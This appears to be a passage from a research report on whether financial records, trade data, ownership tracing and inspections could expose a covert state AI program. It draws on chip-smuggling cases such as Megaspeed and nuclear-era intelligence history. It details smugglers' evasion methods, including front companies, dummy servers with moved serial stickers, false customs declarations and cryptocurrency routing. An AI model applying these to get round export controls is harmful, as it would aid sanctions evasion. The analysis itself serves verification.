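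In May 2025, BIS issued guidance specifically about AI chips. It warned sellers about customers that were founded, or first bought such chips, after October 2022, when the United States began restricting them. It also warned about data centers that could not show they had the power, cooling and space to run what they ordered.

Some recent American cases closely fit these descriptions. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that had never taken part in a real estate deal. Prosecutors say its two owners used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China, and that the group received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. A bank that noticed that the company's payments didn't match its name would have had good reason to ask questions.

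In a larger case in California, the indictment alleges that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid a computer dealer, EarthMade, more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). The alleged payments, about $17.6 million a month, were unusual because shipping companies normally receive money for moving servers.

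Neither account states whether a bank's report started the investigation. American law keeps these reports secret, so prosecutors would rarely disclose one, and the public record is a poor guide to how often banks find such cases. The warning signs are also easy to overrate in hindsight, since an honest cloud company that opened in Malaysia in 2024 would match several of them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, studied similar schemes worldwide in a June 2025 report, *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes*. Proliferation financing is paying for weapons of mass destruction or the materials to make them. Arnold summarizes the report's common methods as front companies and other intermediaries, payments routed through third countries, hidden ownership and virtual currencies. Money launderers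 and tax avoiders use all of these too, so a bank that finds one can rarely tell what it is meant to hide.

The FATF report also found that only 16% of the countries assessed were highly or substantially effective at enforcing the United Nations' financial sanctions on proliferation, even though every UN member is legally required to do so. Banks have no comparable duty to look for payments for AI chips that a foreign government has promised not to buy.

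### Dandong Hongxiang's dollars

In a well-known case, dollar payments led investigators to North Korea's purchasing deals with Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company in a Chinese border city. The company worked openly with Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank, until August 2009, when the US Treasury blacklisted the bank for serving companies connected with North Korea's weapons programs. The blacklisting cut the bank off from the dollar system.

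In September 2016 American prosecutors charged Dandong Hongxiang, its owner and three senior staff. They alleged that the company had set up or acquired at least 22 front companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, and opened accounts for them at Chinese banks. The company allegedly used those accounts to buy goods to sell to North Korea, in deals that a blacklisted bank financed or guaranteed.

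The purchases were in dollars, so the payments went through correspondent banks in the United States. Those banks saw offshore companies with Chinese accounts paying for commodities, and no North Korean name had to appear. But routing the payments through the United States made the records subject to subpoena and gave prosecutors jurisdiction over trade that otherwise had little to do with the country. Prosecutors also went to court to seize the money in 25 accounts at Chinese banks, though they accused none of the banks of wrongdoing.

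C4ADS, working with the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, identified the same company, Dandong Hongxiang, from public records. They used Chinese trade data to show that it had done more than $500 million of business with North Korea in about five years. The goods included aluminum oxide, which can be used in processing nuclear fuel.

The prosecutors say the scheme ran for six years, until September 2015. Investigators also had advantages they would lack with a covert AI program. North Korea trades with few countries, and they could start from the name of the blacklisted bank. A state with a large economy has thousands of companies that import computers, and a dollar payment doesn't show which few are buying for a secret site.

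### Finding the importer

An investigator who has no suspicious payment to trace can start with customs records. Arnold notes that commercial data companies sell records of individual shipments. C4ADS analyzed trade data and more than 100,000 procurement documents to help the New York Times look for restricted Nvidia chips in China. The trade data pointed to a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing from Taiwan servers marked as containing such chips, and had also shipped out similar hardware.

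Kondi used the same kind of data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one server with eight H200s. Kondi would have missed any shipment whose sender described the chips as generic computer parts.

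Kondi also examined Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore and an importer more than 300 times as large. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating the company.

Megaspeed got the Nvidia chips through Aivres Systems, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A list of Nvidia's direct customers might therefore not have included Megaspeed. That may be why Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of both direct and indirect sales, a request described in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

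### Is the company too small for its purchases?

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its new Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. When reporters visited the Singapore office on a weekday, only two employees were there. A letter from the office of Senator Cotton, a Republican, put Megaspeed's purchases at almost 2% of a US company's worldwide data center sales in one year.

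The company's age matches one of the BIS warning signs. The empty office is weaker evidence, because even a very large data center employs only a few hundred people and they don't work at headquarters.

Electricity is a better test. At $40,000 per installed chip, $4.6 billion buys 115,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the larger covert program would have. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 170 megawatts. If the hardware was newer, Epoch AI's rate of $30 billion per gigawatt gives about 150 megawatts. Either way, Megaspeed should have sites with roughly that much power, or be about to open them.

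Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that US officials noticed the volume of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centers. An outsider could have made the same comparison from trade data and a list of sites, without bank records. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as a company renting space it doesn't announce or buying chips before a building is ready.

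### Who controls it?

A company register lists directors and shareholders, but a shareholder may be another company, and the beneficial owner may be several companies further up. Many countries count anyone who holds more than 25% of a company as a beneficial owner, along with anyone who controls it by other means. Stakes multiply along a chain, so a person who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of an importer has an indirect stake of 36%. Control without shares is harder to find, because the registered owner may be following someone else's instructions.

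Megaspeed's registered owner is a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) followed Tan's corporate trail through Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan but did not establish where he was. Another of Tan's companies, Monster Investment, gave the address of a co-working space, where the receptionist found no record of the company among the members.

Singapore's police have since found that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had been Megaspeed's chief executive, its chairwoman and one of its key controllers, according to a government statement reported by The Straits Times. The police warned Huang for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

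Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders", which could be accurate without settling who controlled the company. Kondi concludes only that the beneficial owners "may have ties" to China. The sources also describe the former parent, 7Road, differently. The New York Times calls it a gaming company, while the Office of Senator Cotton calls it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

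Investigators also compare addresses, directors and service providers across companies, since people who run many fronts tend to reuse them. These people also make clerical errors, which Arnold considers a common way for evaders to get caught. UN investigators found several mistakes in the registration of a ship, the MT Koti, that led them to sanctions-evasion networks they had not known about. A shared address proves little by itself, because hundreds of unrelated companies may use one co-working space.

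A company registered in a country with strong institutions can still have unclear ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Chinese ownership of an American company is legal, but an investigator would want to know about it. The United States had planned to make most of its companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, but in March 2025 it exempted those formed in the country.

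### Did the chips arrive?

Only a visit can settle whether the hardware is at the location listed in the paperwork. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Boxed chips could be awaiting installation there or shipment to another country.

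Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates total smuggling to China, cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Some of the unaccounted-for chips may be in Indonesia, where a Megaspeed subsidiary operates. Chinese customers could also use chips in either country over the internet, so even a perfect count of the chips would not show who benefited from them.

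Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says that Huang left on August 30, 2025. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A list of serial numbers that matched the manufacturer's records would be strong evidence, provided someone independent had looked at the machines.

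An inspector also has to check that the machines are real. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* concerns a different buyer, a company in Southeast Asia that ordered about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The defendants then allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, so that they could pass the manufacturer's audit and later a US government inspection. A surveillance camera recorded some of the preparations.

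No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, but that is an administrative decision, and Singapore's investigation continues, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Reuters could not verify press reports that American officials suspected Huang of spying for Beijing, and the Chinese government denies the allegation.

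The Commerce Department had identified suspicious activity and opened its investigation in 2024, so it caught the warning signs reasonably early. More than two years later, officials have not said publicly where all the chips are. A covert program that acquired hardware as fast as Megaspeed did could have finished several training runs in that time.

### Four prosecutions and $974 million

American prosecutors have brought four large cases since late 2025, involving about $974 million in total. This total is only a rough measure of scale because the four amounts represent different things.

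| Case | Amount | What the amount counts | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian pass-through company | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks | Three people charged |
| EarthMade, California | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Owner charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | Chips exported, or nearly exported | Owner and company pleaded guilty, two others charged |
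| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.9 million | Wire transfers allegedly received from China | Four people charged |

Only the Texas figure, 16% of the total, comes from a case with a guilty plea. The largest amount is the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The smaller covert program needs $400 million of chips, so one pass-through company could in principle have equipped it in under a month.

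A payment record for that company would have looked normal, because the company was ordering servers from a manufacturer. Its executives falsely certified that the company would use the servers itself, but they did so in end-user paperwork, which a correspondent bank doesn't ordinarily receive.

The Texas case is the best documented. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The Wire China used court documents to trace one of their purchases. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 a chip if each board held the maximum of eight. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, though the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.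 A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

Lenovo's invoice and the bank records together show that a foreign buyer paid for chips the seller believed would stay in the United States. The invoice by itself shows an American sale, while the bank records show Chinese money going to a company in Texas but not what it was for.

EarthMade allegedly used a similar route, but with a stop abroad. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The $176 million EarthMade received from the two Malaysian companies would cover more than half the cost of the servers. At that rate, about $17.6 million a month, a state would need 23 such dealers to pay for $4 billion of chips in ten months. It could use one very large importer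 instead, but that would draw the kind of questions Megaspeed has faced.

Prosecutors have brought other cases besides these four. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the chips were meant for China. In Singapore, two managers of a cloud company face charges of deceiving Dell and Supermicro about who would receive their servers. Singapore Law Watch's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports that an anonymous tip prompted this investigation. Another man in the case allegedly used a company's bank account without authorization.

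All of these sellers, or the people acting for them, were within reach of a court that could order banks to hand over their records. The exports also broke American law as soon as they left, which gave prosecutors grounds for a case. But a purchase for a covert program might break no law in the seller's country, leaving the police with no crime to investigate.

### Forged papers and invented directors

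Much of company tracing depends on the limits of the people who run front companies, who have to fill in the forms, invent the business and remember which director belongs to which company. Arnold argues that AI is removing those limits. Generative AI can produce convincing identity documents, bank statements and shipping papers in large numbers, and it could create unrelated-looking names and addresses for a whole network of companies. It might also design ownership chains to defeat investigators' checks.

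Arnold distinguishes schemes in which AI helps with a single task from schemes that AI runs largely on its own. His evidence for the first kind is solid. North Korean computer workers, who take remote jobs abroad under false names, have used AI to write résumés and to change their appearance in video interviews. His account of autonomous networks that manage companies and move money is a forecast based on interviews and current trends, and he gives no example of such a network buying restricted goods.

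A state may also gain less from AI than a small criminal group would. It already has the clerks, lawyers and real passports to run a careful network of front companies if it thinks that worthwhile. The larger effect would be on investigators, who would find fewer mistakes like those on the MT Koti's papers. A buyer of $4.6 billion in chips should still be using 150 MW however good its forged invoices are, so AI should weaken comparisons with physical capacity less than it weakens checks on documents.

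Banks are also improving their tools. Arnold cites Project Hertha, a Bank for International Settlements experiment in which machine learning did considerably better than fixed rules at finding financial crime. The experiment used retail payments, where criminals repeat the same tricks thousands of times. A covert program might make a few hundred large purchases, and banks would have few confirmed examples to learn from.

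### Payments that foreign investigators miss

The dollar's role in trade lets American investigators trace payments, but a state can pay in other ways. China has run its own system for international payments in yuan since 2015. A supplier that accepts yuan can be paid without involving a bank in New York. The payer's and supplier's banks still have records, but the United States would have to obtain them from the countries concerned.

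A blacklisted bank can also stay in business. Korea Kwangson allegedly went on financing Dandong Hongxiang's sales for six years after the Treasury cut it off from the dollar. A state that owns its banks can use one with no American business to lose, so threatening to close the bank's correspondent account would have no effect.

Cryptocurrency payments don't pass through correspondent banks. Arnold describes an Iranian maker of navigation modules for military drones that used Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, to get around ordinary payment companies. The sums can be large enough for an AI program. Hackers linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency in a single theft in early 2025, and Arnold cites a Reuters report that the Binance exchange helped Iranian firms trade $8 billion despite sanctions.

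Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. US prosecutors identified the drone supplier's wallet and asked a court to seize its contents. Mixing services, which pool many users' money and pay it out again, make the trail harder to follow. But a large chip dealer is unlikely to accept cryptocurrency from a stranger, so a middleman would probably have to change it into dollars first. A bank would then see the payment to the dealer, though it might not see where the money came from.

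Domestic transfers are the largest gap in payment tracing. If the state makes its own chips, all but $0.4 billion of the larger program's $6.7 billion moves between ministries, state companies and local contractors without passing through a foreign bank.

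## How much hidden chip buying has been found?

The smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips into China is the closest real-world parallel to a covert AI program's purchases. Officials, journalists and researchers have tried to trace these chips, and comparing what they found with estimates of the total smuggled gives a rough idea of how well their methods work.

### How Epoch AI estimated the total

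In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than six times what the larger covert program would need. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate starts from twelve cases that prosecutors or reporters have described, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases make up 89% of that. In one, a Southeast Asian pass-through company ordered $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents). The other involves Megaspeed's missing chips (111,000 H100-equivalents).

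Epoch AI first reduces this figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then cuts the total by roughly another 20%. It then divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that is discovered, which has a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80% (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60%).

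The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. In a rough calculation using midpoints, the Supermicro case contributes 106,000, Megaspeed 56,000 and the other ten cases 30,000. Taking 20% off the total leaves about 154,000. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the full amount is about 614,000. If a tenth does, it is 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it is 192,000. Epoch AI's own simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

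Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of dealers by how many chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 through 2025, which Epoch AI blended with its other estimate to reach 660,000.

### What share came to light?

The documented cases equal 43% of the median estimate, or 45% if rounded up to 300,000. They equal 18% of the high end of the range and nearly all of the low end.

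The 43% is weak evidence that investigators find much of the smuggling, because it counts every allegation in full, including chips that may never have reached China. With the reductions above, the share falls to about 23%, close to the 25% that Epoch AI assumed at the start. Epoch AI based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), so the result is not an independent measurement of how often investigators find smuggled chips.

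The estimate would also have been much lower if the two largest cases had stayed hidden. Applying the same arithmetic to the other ten cases gives only 96,000 chips, even though just as many would have reached China. The estimate from dealers is more independent, but it relies on reporters' interviews with sellers, and some of the same chips may appear in both counts. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence whether investigators find 10% or 80% of smuggled chips.

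*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, used a model to estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of its evidence came from six news outlets and 132 advertisements on Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers listed their stock, and those quantities implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale, though CNAS considered the data unreliable.

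Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, not far from CNAS's. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the Supermicro indictment came out between the two estimates. But Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, so the estimates would probably have been similar anyway.

### How long did discovery take?

A training run may take only months, so how quickly investigators find hidden chip purchases matters as much as what share they find. The table lists some of the largest cases.

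| Case | When the goods or money moved | When it became public | What started the inquiry | Were the chips located? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers, $390 million | 2024 | February 2025 | Anonymous tip | Not publicly |
| Chinese gray market, over $1 billion | April to July 2025 | July 2025 | Journalists | Some on sale, final sites unknown |
| Supermicro servers, $510 million of the $2.5 billion | April to May 2025 | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Not publicly |
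| Megaspeed, $4.6 billion of imports | 2022 to 2025 | 2025 | Official monitoring for chip diversion | About 86,000 of 136,000 |
| EarthMade, $176 million of payments | January to October 2024 | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not publicly |

Journalists were the fastest to find hidden chip sales, probably because dealers will talk to strangers who might be customers. They learned about prices and brands, but seldom about where the chips ended up. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. The order is on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, so the inspection evidently didn't prevent the smuggling.

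Court cases took longer. According to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment on March 19, 2026. That was about ten months after the $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. At the average price in that case, those servers had the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. Running at a third of their rated speed for ten months, they could have performed about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, six times as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

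The Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, a mismatch like Megaspeed's.

Even with those suspicions, the servers were hard to find. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were the dummies described earlier and that the real servers were already in China. One of the three defendants, Willy Sun, signed a plea agreement in November 2026, admitting four counts.

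No public account of these cases credits a bank with starting the inquiry, though banks' reports are secret. The Department of Justice (2026) attributes the Megaspeed investigation to "proactive monitoring" by the Commerce Department, which could have covered payments, trade data or both.

Public records alone have revealed very little hidden chip buying. The university contracts and individual shipments that C4ADS (2026) identified total $15.1 million, or 0.6% of the value of the Supermicro orders.

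### What trade statistics revealed

National trade statistics can show a surge within weeks. In May 2025, TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relayed a social media user's claim, based on Taiwanese government data, that Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion of AI processors in four months, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

The surge raised suspicions of transshipment, but the figures didn't include buyers' identities. Malaysia was also becoming a hub for legitimate data centers (Fortune, 2025), so much of the hardware may have stayed there.

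Comparing the records of two trading partners gives stronger evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A likely explanation for the $3.2 billion gap is that exporters in Malaysia declared the servers as something else, while importers in China had less reason to lie because selling restricted chips is legal there.

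This comparison came out in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers. It would also be less useful for detecting a covert state program, because the state would control one of the two sets of figures and could change them to match the other set.

Malaysian customs officers have caught some false declarations. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the sender had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another interception in October. The two shipments were worth about US$25 million in total, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found, though both were intercepted after the period Juniewicz studied.

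Smuggled chips can also leave traces in models trained on them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These signs don't show who bought the chips, and a developer could have rented them legally abroad. A covert program might also never release a model for outsiders to examine.

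### Why knowing the owner is not enough

Investigators could instead try to account for every AI chip ever sold and look for any that are missing. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (about 78%) have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

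The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In an April 2026 correction, Epoch AI described about 1 million H100-equivalents as roughly 5% of the world total, which implies about 20 million. Another Epoch AI estimate put the total at 15 million by late 2025, so even the world total is uncertain.

The correction gives a sense of how precise these figures are. Epoch AI had forgotten to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, which made the group too large by about 1 million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of the larger covert program.

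Most of the "other" owners are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, national AI projects and research laboratories. It also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A state could requisition chips from a large cloud company instead of buying from the "other" group, and the ownership figures would not change.

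A company can put its chips in any country where it has a building, or rent them to someone else, so knowing who owns chips doesn't establish where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI works out ownership mainly from sales figures and company disclosures. Chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone installs the chips. Epoch AI's separate map of data centers covers only about 15% of the world's computing capacity. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that even when the map is right about a building, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

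Newer data can place chips in a country, but not at the specific address an inspector would need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool, released in October 2026, that uses customs records and domestic production figures. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### An easier case in Ohio

Tracing an owner is much easier once the site is known. In Piqua, Ohio, residents were fighting a 600-acre data center project whose developer, J5 LLC, would not reveal who owned it. City officials had signed an agreement to keep the name secret.

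Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* used company filings to identify Meta as the likely owner. J5's Nevada branch had listed its address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters. The branch's manager had been a senior lawyer at Facebook, as Meta was formerly called.

The reporters then checked all 78 companies in a public database that listed one of J5's signatories as an officer. Six had links to data centers, and four of those were already confirmed as Meta's. This is weak evidence by itself, because the officer works for a firm that sets up companies for many clients. The headquarters address is much stronger evidence. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment.

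One of the six, Hatchbo LLC, is closer to what an investigator of a covert program would face. It had agreed to a ten-year rental of 500 MW of power equipment, more than three times what the larger program needs. The deal appeared in the equipment supplier's stock-market filing, and Hatchbo had registered in Arkansas. But the state's environmental regulator had no permit applications when Hunterbrook asked for them. Hunterbrook did not find a site and could not confirm that Meta was the customer.

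Meta was also an easy target because it apparently wanted privacy from neighbors and competitors, and had no reason to hide from the government that kept the company register. A state hiding an AI program could register a front company with a false address and forbid anyone to publish the filing.

### How would a state differ from smugglers?

A state would be harder to catch than a commercial smuggler. It buys for itself, so it doesn't need to advertise, and investigators would lose the online listings and talkative dealers behind much of the evidence on smuggling in China. It can also tell its own customs officers to let a shipment through, and it can wait years between purchases. A smuggler has to keep selling to make money, and once investigators catch one, the records can reveal earlier deals. If the state buys chips made at home, there may be no smuggling to detect.

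In other ways a state would be easier to catch than smugglers, because it has to bring thousands of chips together, power them and keep them running. Smugglers can sell a few hundred chips to each of many buyers, and their involvement ends with the sale.

Other governments would also probably search harder for a breach of an AI agreement than they have for smuggled chips. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls, which cover many goods besides AI chips. Intelligence agencies looking for a rival's secret AI program would have far more money and could intercept messages as well as read invoices. The smuggling record may therefore understate what a determined search could find, although those agencies would be investigating a state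 instead of a computer dealer.

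## Did money and purchases expose secret nuclear programs?

Intelligence agencies have searched for other states' secret nuclear programs since the Second World War. A bomb program costs billions, takes thousands of people and usually needs foreign equipment, so these searches provide the longest record available for judging whether purchases expose a hidden state project.

### How accurate were the estimates?

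In a 2018 article in Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass summarized several years of archival research on how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculations, the American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German agencies got half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, agencies had underestimated programs ten times as often as they had overestimated them. One famous overestimate came in 2002, when American analysts misread Iraq's aluminum tubes.

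The 90% figure may overstate how well the agencies detected secret programs. Bollfrass's summary doesn't explain how he scored an estimate, and most countries have never tried to build a bomb. If five of 100 countries had secret programs, an agency that reported no program in any country would be right 95% of the time but miss all five.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) scored American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if it gave odds above 50% to something that happened in the stated period, or odds below 50% to something that didn't. About a fifth of the assessments relied on words like "might" and were too vague to score. Of the other 199, close to 80% were correct.

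Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives separate results for predictions that a state would move toward nuclear weapons and predictions that it would not. Readers can use those percentages to calculate how well an analyst who always answered "no" would have done.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" predictions that were correct | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| "No" predictions that were correct | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
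| Analysts' overall accuracy | 49% | 87% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the 1950s the analysts did worse than someone who always said no, partly because they expected countries such as Canada, Italy and Sweden to seek the bomb. In the 1960s they had real skill, but they still predicted "no" in 13 of the 56 cases (23%) where the answer turned out to be yes. That miss rate is more relevant to a covert program than the overall accuracy. Miller scored judgments about intentions, though, so the results can't confirm Bollfrass's figures, which also cover technical progress.

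An older conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Bollfrass. It examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons and found that the United States overestimated their programs much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly. The two studies may disagree partly because they count different cases. A sample limited to states that tried leaves out the easy, correct estimates of states that didn't, and a study that covers the 1950s includes that decade's false alarms. Neither difference is obviously enough to reverse a ten-to-one ratio, so the ratio warrants some caution.

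### Why didn't imports make programs easier to judge?

Bollfrass found that estimates of import-heavy nuclear programs were typically less accurate than estimates of other programs. He calls this counterintuitive, since international supply chains should be easier to track than domestic ones. The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect a covert AI program through its foreign purchases.

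A possible explanation is that analysts judged a country by its own industry, while imports let it skip steps. Cables in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* show that in September 1978 the State Department thought Pakistan lacked the skills and industry to finish a French-designed plutonium plant soon. The department also cited the "enormous" problems of building uranium centrifuges. Pakistan was already shopping abroad for what its factories could not make.

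Importing also spreads the evidence across several governments. If a program buys from firms in six countries, each government may see only one ambiguous order, and some of them do not want to lose the sale.

The finding could also have little to do with imports. Bollfrass found that agencies misjudged larger and more complex programs more often, including those that produced nuclear energy. Such programs may import more, and their lawful purchases help hide the rest. His summary doesn't separate these effects. The comparison also doesn't show that trade records were useless, because the estimates of import-heavy programs might have been even worse without them.

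Israel's program had foreign suppliers in France and Norway. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, American pressure on those two countries might have stopped the program at the start. But an American review in January 1961 concluded that the United States had failed to detect it early enough. West German intelligence told the chancellor in 1974 that Israel had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, but in 1985 it still had not found proof that Israel had any bombs.

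Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies tended to assess a nuclear program more accurately when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear sites, had stricter inspection rights there, even though the inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared sites. Analysts also learned from which restrictions a government refused to accept in treaty negotiations. The parties drafting an AI agreement would get similar clues before anyone had bought a chip.

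### Pakistan's inverters

A uranium centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. Inverters, which convert electricity to a chosen frequency, keep the centrifuges at the right speed. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* recounts that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands. He took them home in 1976, but Pakistan still had to buy much of the equipment.

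European officials noticed one of the first attempts. In October 1975, on the sidelines of a security meeting of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, Dutch officials mentioned a Pakistani approach about inverters to Emerson, an American company with operations in Britain. Nobody proposed further action. A later letter from Britain's Department of Energy, summarized in *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), gives three reasons, all reasonable grounds for ignoring a single inquiry: the inverter model was unclassified, inverters had many uses outside the nuclear industry, and governments did not yet consider Pakistan a "sensitive" country.

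The British later discovered that Pakistan had bought inverters from Emerson in 1977 and was trying to get more, according to a New York Times story summarized in *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023). The next order, for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, made the purpose clearer because the way the buyer had written the specifications suggested a nuclear use. *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a press report that Emerson would not give up the contract while the government was still checking whether its export rules covered inverters. A member of Parliament had already warned the trade department about the order.

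In November 1978 Britain banned the inverter exports and asked other supplier countries to do the same. The ban came too late to stop one shipment. The buyer also had similar inverters from an earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough design information to have an ordinary electronics manufacturer build more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023).

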